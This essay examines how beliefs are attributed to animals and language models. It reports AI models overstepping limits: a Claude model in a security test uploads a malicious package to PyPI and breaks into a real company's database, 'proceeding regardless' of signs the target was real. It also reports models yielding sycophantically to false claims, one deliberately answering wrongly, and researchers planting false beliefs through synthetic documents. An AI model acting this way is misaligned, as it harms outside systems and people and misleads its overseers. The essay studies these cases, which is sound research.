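One of Starzak and Newen's examples is a rat in a maze with eight arms. The rat learns that if it finds ordinary food in arm 2 in the morning, it will find chocolate in arm 7 at midday. They argue that the rat's information about the maze has separate parts for the kind of food, the place and the time. They also argue that rats can quickly rearrange these parts, because rats learn new rules of this sort and can treat one maze as two separate systems with three relevant arms each.

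This example is less convincing as evidence that the rat can use the information for different purposes, because going to arm 7 could be a habit that depends on what happened in the morning. The reward-as-cue agent in the two-step task works this way, treating the last result as part of its present situation. Such a rat would need to remember the morning but would not need any record that arm 7 contains chocolate. To test whether the rat has such a record, an experimenter could let it eat its fill of chocolate shortly before midday. A rat that knows what is in arm 7 should then be less keen to go there.

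Scrub jays provide better evidence of recombination. They hide worms and peanuts, and later look for the worms first because they prefer them. Once enough time has passed for the worms to go bad, the jays look for the peanuts instead. Carruthers adds in *On Being Simple Minded* that jays can learn separately how fast different foods decay, and will then visit the faster-decaying ones first. A jay that had stored only how good each hiding place was could not apply what it learned about decay to the right places, so the jays must have kept a record of which food they had hidden where.

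Starzak and Newen do not think any of this sharply separates believers from other animals. Vervet monkeys have a fixed way of escaping from each kind of predator, but they use what they know about each other in many different ways. Starzak and Newen would say the monkeys' information about each other is more belief-like than their information about predators.

### Saying what the animal believes

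Even if an animal has beliefs, we may not be able to say what they are. A dog that barks up a tree after a squirrel seems to believe that the squirrel is in the tree, but it presumably doesn't believe that trees are plants or that paper comes from wood. In 1979 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that what a belief is about depends on its connections to other beliefs. If so, we can express a creature's belief in our own words only if the creature shares enough of our other beliefs, and a dog doesn't share enough of them.

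Davidson drew a stronger conclusion from a similar idea. He thought a belief about squirrels requires endless other beliefs about them, most of them true, so a dog can't have one. Stich allowed that the dog might have beliefs. But if we can never say what they are, it is hard to see how they could explain why the dog is barking.

Starzak and Newen reply that we can find out whether an animal has beliefs before we know what it believes, by seeing how flexibly it uses information. They add that we rarely describe people's beliefs exactly either. They borrow the example of Davy, a boy who comes home in tears after his first day at school. His mother says that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. This explains the tears, even if Davy doesn't know that the teacher is Mexican. Since no two people share all their background beliefs, we couldn't describe each other's beliefs either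 if our descriptions had to match them exactly.

Carruthers makes a similar point about an ape that pokes a stick into a termite mound. We don't know how the ape thinks of termites, or whether it distinguishes them from ants. We can still say *of* the termites that the ape believes they are in the mound, and experiments can show which things its concept covers. Even if we can't think the ape's thoughts ourselves, it could still have them, just as Einstein had thoughts that we might never be able to think.

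These replies justify describing what a rat believes about a lever. When we say that it believes pressing brings pellets, we mean that its state concerns this food, not that it knows what a factory-made pellet is. An experimenter can test how specific that state is by spoiling a similar food and seeing whether the rat still presses. If no experiment could distinguish two descriptions of a state's content, as may be the case for the frog that snaps at both flies and lead pellets, behaviour doesn't settle between them.

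### One rat, three accounts

Suppose a rat chooses its paths using only a successor representation. A short path and a long path lead to some pellets, and the rat prefers the short one. If the experimenter spoils the pellets, the rat loses interest in both paths at once. But when the pellets are good again and the experimenter shows it a barrier across the short path, the rat still runs from the start straight to the barrier instead of taking the long path, as the simulated agent did. Does this rat believe that the short path leads to pellets?

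A dispositionalist would say that the rat partly has the belief. It takes the path when it wants pellets and stays put when it doesn't, as a believer would. But a believer would also draw the obvious conclusion from the barrier, and this rat doesn't. An identical rat that never meets a barrier also only partly has the belief, because a disposition concerns what the rat would do if it met one. Schwitzgebel holds that once we have described all these tendencies and anything the rat feels, there is nothing more to find out about whether it has the belief.

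Dennett would look for the description that predicts the rat's behaviour most economically. Before the barrier is added, "it believes that the short path leads to pellets" predicts that behaviour very well. Afterwards, an interpreter who assumes that the rat is rational will wrongly expect it to take the long path. The interpreter can keep attributing the belief to the rat and note an exception, but if exceptions accumulate, it becomes simpler to say that the rat follows an old forecast. Hurley's view suits this rat well, because she thinks that animals can have reasons that work only in some contexts, which she calls "islands of practical rationality". Davidson would say that the rat has no beliefs, since it can't speak.

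Hurley gives a real example of such patchy flexibility. Rats are less inclined to approach the place where food arrives if the food has made them ill. But like the chicks that chased their food bowl, they keep approaching the place when doing so means they don't get the food.

Representationalists would look inside the imaginary rat, and they would disagree about whether its forecast is a belief. The forecast came to guide the rat because pellets did follow the short path, so it meets Dretske's condition. The rat can use the forecast for more than one purpose and consults it instead of trying out the route, so the forecast also seems to meet Millikan's and Ramsey's conditions. But Carruthers requires beliefs to be separate states with an inner structure that affects what they do, and Fodor, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also require structure. The forecast has no separate part for the blocked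 step, so on their view it isn't a belief.

Starzak and Newen would call the forecast belief-like to some degree, because it combines well with what the rat wants but poorly with what the rat learns elsewhere.

### A disagreement about facts or about a word?

These philosophers could agree on what the rat does and what it has stored, and all predict its next run correctly, but still disagree about whether it believes anything, because in this case they disagree about the word "belief".

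In a discussion under *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, one reader proposed using separate terms for the pattern that people recognise in each other and for the inner states that cognitive scientists study. Schwitzgebel agreed that there is "a terminological choice" to make. He would keep "belief" for the pattern, because that is what most people care about when they use the word.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that the dispute is merely verbal. They think a belief is whatever best explains what we know about beliefs, such as how they change and how people infer one from another. If structured representations best explain these things, beliefs are structured representations, just as a cold is the viral infection that causes sneezing and not the sneezing itself.

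The factual question here is about how minds work. Schwitzgebel argues for this with a dilemma for representationalists. If they say that anything with the right dispositions has the representation, they agree with him in different words. If they specify how the mind must store and retrieve the representation, they make a claim that could turn out to be false, and he bets that it will. He concedes that if Mandelbaum's theory proved exactly right, scientists would have a stronger reason to use "belief" for the states it describes.

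So the imaginary rat's detour doesn't settle which account of belief is correct, but we can learn a lot about a real rat by testing whether it takes the detour. If it takes the long path after learning about the barrier separately, the dispositionalist has found another part of the pattern of behaviour that makes up the belief, and the representationalist has evidence that the rat stores the steps of the route. If it runs to the barrier, both can conclude that it didn't combine two things it had been shown.

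## What do a language model's statements show about what it believes?

Unlike a rat, a language model can answer questions about almost anything. We would usually take the same answers from a person as excellent evidence of what that person believes. They are weaker evidence of what a model believes, because developers build models to produce the kind of text that people write.

### How a language model comes to make statements

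Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. In the first, a neural network (a large web of simple units with adjustable connections) receives text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words of it. At each point it has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and training adjusts the connections to make the right token more likely. The result is a "base model" that computes

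P(next token | all the tokens so far)

A language model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A base model continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably answer questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers then train it on examples of good replies and on people's rankings of its own replies.

Suppose a language model states that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It may have stored this information and state it because it takes it to be true. It may instead be continuing a familiar text, since "Canberra" so often follows "the capital of Australia is". Or it may be playing a character who would say this, such as a well-informed assistant. A model that plays characters can produce false statements just as fluently. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) mentions a model that the AI company Anthropic put in charge of a vending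 machine in its offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and planned to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Some critics dismiss the first explanation because a language model only predicts the next token, an argument Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The first stage of training rewards prediction, but that doesn't show how the trained network predicts, and the second stage rewards other things. They add that language models are not literally like Block's machine with its stored conversations, because the models can memorise only a limited amount and they produce sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. A sceptic can still say that a model copes only with questions similar to those in its training. If so, it should do badly when a question departs from the usual pattern.

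### The gaming problem

In 2022, a Google engineer named Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings. It had told him that being switched off would be "exactly like death" for it. The philosophers Andrews and Birch use this case to introduce what they call the gaming problem in *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience*. A person's report of fear is evidence of fear, but LaMDA was built to imitate text full of reports of fear that people find believable, so it would produce similar reports whether or not it felt anything.

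The same problem arises with nonverbal behaviour, even when there is no intention to deceive. The essay, which York University's news site YFile (2023) carried in full, also describes a robotic patient for training doctors. The robot registers how hard the doctor presses and imitates the expression of a person in pain, so its expression is not evidence that it feels pain. An octopus has no data on human pain behaviour to imitate, so if it shows a long list of signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain.

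Andrews and Birch's argument is about feelings and applies only partly to belief. A system can imitate a frightened person's words without feeling fear, but it needs a lot of information about Australia to answer hundreds of new questions as someone who knows the country well would. The gaming problem therefore gives us little reason to think that a model lacks information. It gives us more reason to doubt a model's descriptions of its own mind, such as "I firmly believe that". Shevlin argues that training on human writing already explains why models talk like this, so we don't need to suppose that the descriptions are true.

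Andrews and Birch point out the practical difficulty that their own essay will end up in the training data of future models, along with other writing about how to recognise a mind. Experiments on rats don't have this problem, because rats can't read about tests such as outcome devaluation.

### Beliefs without known desires

Inferring an animal's beliefs from its behaviour requires some idea of what it wants. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at animals' drives. Researchers disagree about what drives language models have, or whether they have any. A model might make a false statement because it has a false belief and aims to inform, or because it has a true belief and aims to please.

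In one example from Smith and colleagues, a user asks Google's model Gemma a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a bioweapon, and tells Gemma to reply with a single letter. Gemma gives a wrong letter, but often goes on to explain that it is deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It would be odd for a liar to admit this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely compromising between refusing to help and obeying the instruction to give a letter than lying for a good reason.

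With people, we can often check words against deeds. A model that only chats does nothing except produce words, so if it says two incompatible things, it isn't obvious which of them we should count as its belief. (A model that can also use tools gives researchers more to go on.)

Researchers can learn something about a model's role-play by inviting it to stop. Smith and colleagues used a scenario from MASK, a test of honesty, in which the model is a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze as a novelist would. When the researchers told models in MASK scenarios that they could stop role-playing and asked them about themselves, the models almost always went back to calling themselves Gemini.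 But when the instructions stated that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to call itself anything else. Instructions to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction may have changed what Gemini believed about itself. This is plausible, since a claim about which company made a model is much easier to believe than one about a job under the White House. If they are right, some of a model's false statements are honest mistakes caused by its instructions, and others are role-play.

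### Asking the same thing in other ways

If a model believes something, its answers should reflect that belief however one asks. The philosopher Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tested this informally with ChatGPT 3.5. The model said that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then said that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that an admirer who wanted to see the town where he married should go there. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these replies only by attributing to it the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. On another trial, however, the model said that he had married in Paris.

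In a more systematic study from 2024, Moore and colleagues reworded questions, translated them and changed their format. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) reports that the study found models reasonably consistent on simple factual topics and less so on controversial ones. Agreement between languages is more impressive than agreement between rewordings, because a sentence and its translation may share hardly any words. But people write the same facts in many languages, so a model could have learned each version separately.

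A stricter test is whether the model accepts what follows from its statements. Millière and Buckner mention that some models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on altered versions of the old riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. If someone changes the riddle to two kilograms of feathers and the model still answers that the weights are equal, it is probably repeating the answer to the original riddle.

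A logical mistake doesn't rule out belief, though. People accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable, and Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models in 2024.

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why contradictions are hard to interpret. People constantly contradict each other in writing, so a model that agrees with both a claim and its denial may be doing exactly what the first stage of training rewarded. Testing this requires control over how contradictory the training text is. In a companion study, members of the same team controlled this by training a new model on partly artificial text, and the model's probabilities roughly matched the degree of contradiction in the text. Some of the inconsistency in ordinary models may also come from contradictions in their training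 text.

### How confident is the model?

People hold some beliefs more strongly than others, and philosophers call the strength of a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, a credence. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to calculate a model's credence in a claim p from the probabilities it gives to possible replies when someone asks whether p is the case:

cr(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

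The formula divides the probability of assent (replies such as "yes" or "sure") by the combined probability of assent and dissent (replies such as "no" or "never"), leaving out evasive replies. If a model asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia assigns 66% probability to assent, 22% to dissent and 12% to evasion, its credence is 0.66/0.88 = 0.75.

Now suppose the same model, asked whether Canberra is *not* the capital, has a credence of 0.45. The two credences add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. We can show that this is a fault by scoring how far credences are from the truth. A credence's distance from the truth is its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. The score is the sum of the squares of these distances, and a lower score is better.

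| Credences in the claim and its denial | Score if Canberra is the capital | Score if it is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 and 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.865 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the truth is. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that credences which break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way. This gives a system a reason to avoid such credences if it aims at the truth, but not if it aims only to predict text.

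A model's credences should also match its accuracy, so that about three quarters of the claims in which it has a credence of 0.75 are true. This is useful to know, but it doesn't separate belief from imitation very well, because a model that only reproduced how often people say things would also do well wherever most people are right. Questions that most people get wrong would separate the two better.

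It is also unclear whether any of these numbers measure strength of belief. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that all three common methods of measuring it are unreliable. One is to ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text and can vary by chance. Another is to use the probability of "yes", but researchers then have to explain why the probability of a word should count as confidence in a claim.

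The third method is to ask many times and count the answers. The count depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely token and that can be changed without changing the network. Suppose "yes" is three times as likely as "no" at a temperature of 1, and no other reply is possible. The model then says "yes" 75% of the time. At 0.5, the odds rise from three to one to nine to one, so it says "yes" 90% of the time, and at zero it always says "yes".

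### Arguing with a model about the shape of the Earth

Sokol and colleagues tested whether models stick to what they say when someone argues with them. They were looking for *core* beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer an objection, because so much else depends on them. They chose five claims: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They admit that the last is less central than the others.

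In each conversation, the researchers stated the opposite of a true claim, the model corrected them, and they then pressured it without offering any evidence about the claim. Sometimes they appealed to friendship and trust. They also argued that a model merely repeats its training data and so can't know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement, but not if it said it wasn't certain while still affirming the true claim.

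They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and claim. All the earlier models gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough to make each of them do so. Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner, for example, accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends have to trust each other. Some of the later models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected such appeals and explained what was wrong with them. But every model eventually gave in to some mixture of sceptical arguments and criticism of how it was arguing.

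Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims did not function as core beliefs under these conditions. They would expect a person to admit defeat in the argument and go on believing that the Earth is round, but no model did this. They did not test people, though, and they counted a model as having given in if it did so in any of the five conversations, so the results don't show how often models give in. The improvement within four months suggests that the results will soon be out of date.

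The study is weaker evidence about whether models have ordinary beliefs. If a clever sceptic talks someone out of a belief, that person still held it beforehand. Sticking to a belief is also a virtue only when the other side has no evidence. Sokol and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wilie and colleagues in which models had to revise their conclusions in light of new information. Even large models scored close to chance, because they sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes failed to change them when they should have.

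It is also doubtful that the models that gave in had changed their minds. The researchers told them not to treat the false claim as a supposition, and did not count replies that openly did so, but they acknowledge that a model could play along without saying so. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described a sun that circles overhead like a lamp under the ceiling of a vast room. It could have been working out the consequences of a new belief, but the description reads more like a story. An invitation to stop role-playing, like the one Smith and colleagues used, might have shown which it was.

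### Does a model assert anything?

Frankish suggests that a language model wants only to play the "chat game", which would explain why it might say whatever a conversation seems to call for. The player receives text and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, which normally means truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. An instruction can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction. Frankish compares the model to a chess computer, which we can understand perfectly well by supposing that it wants only to play chess. To give models the benefit of the doubt, he adopts a "shallow" theory of belief, on which only patterns of response matter, and by this standard ChatGPT has millions of beliefs. But people inform and warn each other because they have needs that depend on other people, and he sees no such needs in a model. He therefore thinks that when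 ChatGPT says that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it makes a good move in the game but doesn't assert anything.

One could describe a person's conversation in the same way. Frankish replies that people's words are connected with everything else they do, and that we need to attribute many more desires to them to make sense of it all.

This account is weakest on the content of a model's beliefs. A model might believe that Balzac married in Berdychiv, or only that the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is useful for making good replies. Frankish suspects that both descriptions predict the same replies, in which case a shallow theory treats them as equivalent. A representationalist can't treat them as equivalent, because if Balzac married elsewhere, a state that represents where he married is wrong, but a state that represents what makes a good reply might still be right.

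Hofweber and colleagues use a similar distinction to test for belief. They grant that a model may have states that represent the world and ask what would make those states *beliefs*. If you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, you haven't made a mistake, but if you believe it, you have. Beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas a base model's states are only supposed to help predict text. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, a state that led the model to write "Sydney" would be working correctly. On this view, even an accurate representation of the world inside a base model would not consist of beliefs.

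The second stage of training can change this. If people reward true answers, training selects states because they help to produce true answers, and being true becomes part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues concede that people can reward only what they *think* is true. People may also reward what they like to hear. Sokol and colleagues cite research suggesting that models agree with users too readily because the people who rated their replies preferred agreement. Such training gives a state the function of pleasing people, which is not the function of a belief.

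Like Dretske's, this account makes belief depend on history, so two models could give identical answers to every question even if only one of them had beliefs. To find out which, we would have to ask the developers how they trained each one.

Shevlin is more concerned with what explains a model's current performance. He takes seriously the view that language models merely play roles, which would account for the blue blazer. But we explain an actor's portrayal of an angry character by what the actor knows and intends. If a model plays a helpful assistant that takes in new information and pursues a goal over a long task, something must also explain how it does this. Shevlin therefore favours treating models as "minimal cognitive agents", which may have beliefs and desires but probably not emotions or bodily sensations. He thinks belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how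 well a state responds to evidence and how freely it combines with other states. A model might score well on some dimensions and badly on others, since much of what it learns from a user disappears when the conversation ends.

The actor comparison shows that a model could be playing a character and still have information about the world, since an actor must know some geography to play a good geography teacher. It doesn't prove that models have beliefs, because training might produce the performance without an actor behind it.

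Other philosophers disagree about how much conversation can show about a model's beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Cappelen and Dever (2025) based on our everyday practice of saying that a model *answered* a question. On this view, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer, so if we are justified in saying that models answer, we are also justified in attributing beliefs and intentions to them. The gaming problem is a serious difficulty for this argument, because the practice developed among speakers who had not learned to talk by imitating trillions of words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) more cautiously think that models have inner representations, but doubt that these amount to beliefs when a model's answers change so much with the wording of a question. Millière and Buckner recommend combining carefully controlled tests on new material with studies of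 what happens inside the models.

### One claim in five formats

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Many people think the capital is Sydney. The table lists five ways to ask and what we would expect under each explanation.

| What the researcher asks | The model takes it to be true | It continues familiar text | It plays an agreeable character |
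| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
| The same question in Welsh | Canberra | Less reliable | Canberra |
| Could an ambassador to Australia live within walking distance of both the embassy and the sea? | No | Perhaps yes, because so much writing about Australia mentions beaches | No |
| Write a line for a tourist who thinks the capital is Sydney. Now leave the story and name the capital. | Sydney, then Canberra | Perhaps Sydney both times | Sydney, then Canberra |
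| I've lived in Australia all my life, and the capital is Sydney. Isn't it? | Canberra | Either | Sydney |

The first question is almost useless, because every explanation predicts the same answer. The question about the ambassador is the best test of whether the model is just continuing familiar text. To answer it, the model has to work out that the embassy will be in the capital, and that Canberra is a long way from the coast. The test works only while few people have written about that question, so a careful researcher would invent new questions for each model.

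A model that gets the first four right and gives in on the fifth is probably being agreeable. The researcher can check by asking about the ambassador again in the same conversation. If the model has just agreed that the capital is Sydney but still says that the ambassador can't live by the sea, it has kept the information about Canberra and changed only its answer about the capital. If it recommends a house near the harbour, the researcher can ask it to stop role-playing and see whether it goes back to saying that the capital is Canberra.

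A model that answers all five correctly might still have learned each answer separately. To test this, the researcher could start a new conversation with a convincing news report that the government and all the embassies have moved to Darwin, which is on the coast. A model that draws all its answers from one piece of information should now name Darwin in both English and Welsh, and tell the ambassador to look for a house by the sea. A model that had only learned to answer "no" to questions about embassies and beaches would still answer "no".

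## Do language models act on what they say they believe?

A model that has read the news report about Darwin may name Darwin as the capital but still address a parcel to Canberra when a user asks it to send one to the French embassy. We would then doubt that it believed the report. We often trust what people do over what they say because saying something takes little effort. With a language model, there is another reason to give actions more weight. Its developers trained it to answer questions well, so a good answer may reflect only that training. They almost certainly never trained it to address parcels in a world where Australia's government sits in Darwin, so if the news report leads it to change the address, it has applied what it read to a task it wasn't trained on.

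A language model acts by writing a search query or a command in a fixed format, which an ordinary program then carries out. Developers train models to write these just as they train them to make statements, so an action isn't automatically better evidence of belief than a statement. It is better evidence when the situation is new to the model, as pressing a lever for a spoiled food is new to a rat.

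In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, on almost all theories of belief, agents built around language models can have beliefs. One of their examples comes from a simulated town called Smallville. A program stores each resident's observations as sentences in a file, picks out the important and relevant ones, and passes them to a language model, which writes a plan for the day. One resident, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited everyone in town and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that, for such an agent, believing something means having a sentence in its file that states it.

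This would make an agent's beliefs unusually easy to read. But a sentence in the file has no effect unless the program retrieves it. An agent could have "the party starts at five" in its file and still turn up at six, much as the driver who had read about the closed bridge set off towards it. To find out whether the sentence guides the agent, an experimenter has to change it and see whether the agent's plans change too.

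### Telling an agent that its data is out of date

Outcome devaluation suggests how to run such a test. Suppose an agent plans train journeys and can look up times in database A or database B. It has used A for weeks. While discussing something else, the user mentions that nobody has updated A since March. Later, the user asks for a train next Tuesday. The agent can still get a timetable from A, just as the rat could still expect pellets from the lever, but the timetable is no longer worth having.

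The researcher records which database the agent opens first, before it sees any results it could learn from. For comparison, the user tells other copies of the agent that nobody has updated a *hotel* database since March. If those copies still open A and the first group opens B, general wariness after a complaint doesn't explain the difference. Unlike with rats, the researcher can start as many identical copies as the experiment needs and test each one only once.

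An agent could pass without believing anything about A's timetable. Its training text probably contains many exchanges in which someone calls a source outdated and the other person stops using it, so the remark might make the agent less likely to write A's name in a command. The agent might also treat the remark as a polite instruction not to use A. Or it might have written "use B" in its notes when it read the remark, and now be following that note with no record of the reason.

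Two further tests would help to separate these explanations from belief. First, the user could ask which trains ran in January. B holds only current times, so an agent that believes A stopped updating in March should go back to A, whereas one that avoids whatever a user has criticised should not. Then the user could mention that B copies its times from A every night. An agent that combines the two remarks should stop trusting B as well, but one following its note will keep using B. This second test resembles the swapped rooms, where the successor agent failed, because both require an agent to combine two things it learned separately.

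If the agent fails, it may still have the belief. It may have lost track of the remark in a long conversation, or judged that an old timetable was good enough.

### Bets and games

A bet is another way to compare a stated belief with a choice. Suppose that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs three, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with a probability p of being right can expect

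p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.75. If it reports that it is 60% sure and answers anyway, it can expect to lose 0.6 points.

Language models sometimes fail to act on the confidence they state. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026), the philosopher Eno Agolli cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. It found that models did not use their stated confidence to decide when to withhold an answer, even when the penalty for wrong answers was high enough to make withholding the better option.

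Another measure of confidence predicts behaviour better. In work from 2025 that Agolli also describes, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, then gave it advice that contradicted the answer. The model was very sensitive to the advice below a certain level of confidence and abruptly became resistant above it. So a model's reported confidence can be a poor guide to its choices even though its calculated confidence predicts them. It is still unclear whether calculated confidence measures strength of belief.

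Interpreting a model's bets also requires an assumption about its goals. A model that answers at 60% confidence may be ignoring its confidence, or it may prioritise seeming helpful over scoring points.

Games reduce this problem because the rules fix what counts as winning. Suppose a model wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, and it says the opponent will probably choose heads. It should then choose heads too. If the experimenter changes the rules so that the model wins by choosing the opposite side, it should keep its prediction and switch to tails. A model that does this across many unfamiliar games is combining its prediction with its goal.

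In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) hold that having beliefs, desires and intentions requires robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions for inner representations under several theories. They also find some evidence of the right dispositions, particularly in games, but conclude that the data are inconclusive. This caution seems reasonable, because a model can play well in one setting and still fail to act on the same information in another.

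### Planting a false belief

A researcher can make a cleaner comparison by giving a model one new belief and seeing what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false claims, including that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). For each claim, they started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including background, supporting reasons and possible consequences. They then tried three ways of getting a model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to accept the claim.

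The simplest method was to put the claim in the model's instructions. Another language model wrote 20 sets of instructions, making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers used the set that worked best. They also tried AlphaEdit, which alters selected connections in the network so that, for example, "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to "450°F".

The third method is synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes tens of thousands of documents that take the claim for granted, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. It lists types of document, generates ideas for each type, writes the documents, then criticises and revises them. The researchers trained the target model to predict the text of 40,000 such documents, each starting with a tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the claim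 too often in reply to unrelated questions, which suggests a habit of mentioning it more than a belief in it.

To measure *generality*, Slocum's team gave the model tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. These included writing code for a smart oven, describing temperature safety rules for commercial bakeries, and roughly estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so a model that believes the claim should arrive at a different budget. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous replies.

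The researchers measured *robustness* by challenging the model. In one test, they told it that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

| Method | Guides distant tasks | Survives challenges |
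| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Yes, except for the most absurd claims | Often not |
| Direct editing | Mostly not | No |
| Synthetic documents | Yes, except for the most absurd claims | Yes, for most claims |

Models trained on the documents often tried to persuade their opponent, citing supporting details from the invented world. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six of the claims and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, but this made almost no difference to whether it accepted them. In one case, Qwen noted that 350°F was the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

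These results are much better evidence of belief than a correct answer to a direct question. Code for an oven is very different from a textbook, so the model was not just continuing the kind of text it had trained on. The untrained model is also a control, because it differs only in not having seen the documents. However, the descriptions on which the documents were based included consequences of each claim, so some of the documents may have discussed bakery safety or the wear on ovens. A stricter experiment would test the model on a consequence that none of the 40,000 documents mentioned.

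Some of the claims are also weak tests. The claims fell into four categories, ranging from events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS, to absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For the recent events, the untrained model often already favoured the false version, because the researchers had chosen true events that were surprising.

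A model given the claim only in its instructions did well on the distant tasks but often gave up the claim under pressure. It could have been acting like an employee who follows a handbook without believing it. But as with the models that gave in about the shape of the Earth, giving up the claim doesn't prove that the model never believed it. Slocum and colleagues also rely on measurements of the model's internal activity to argue that it did not really believe the claim.

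*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the convenience of instructions with the effect of training on documents. Its method trains a model on 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, listing the relevant facts in the instructions each time, so that the model will treat any facts listed in new instructions as true. This worked better than giving an ordinary model the same facts, but the trained model still abandoned the facts more easily under repeated objections than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

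Even after document training, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it. A dispositionalist would call this an in-between case of belief. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view, the model might have stored both this law and the correct inverse square law, and retrieved a different one for each task.

### When the evidence changed the words but not the actions

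In real incidents, nobody has planted a belief in the model, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it believed. Anthropic faced this problem after some of its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

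One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a real company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

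If Mythos 5 attacked *because* it believed the internet was simulated, then weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by returning to points in the recorded session, editing the evidence the model saw, and letting it continue many times. At the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, the results were roughly as follows.

| Evidence added | Says the target may be real | Acts outside the test |
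| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 45% |
| Signs of a real system | 88% | 45% |
| Signs of a simulation | Almost never | 45% |

The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one continuation, it wrote that the site looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the computer was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

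This counts against the explanation Anthropic gave in July, but it doesn't show that the model believed the internet was real. The 88% is how often the model mentioned the possibility, not how likely it thought the possibility was. When the researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 10% of answers without signs of a real system and 17% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model may have thought harm was unlikely, or it may have thought harm was quite likely and cared too little to stop. The second is closer to what Anthropic means when it calls the behaviour reckless. The same actions fit different combinations of belief and desire, as they do with animals.

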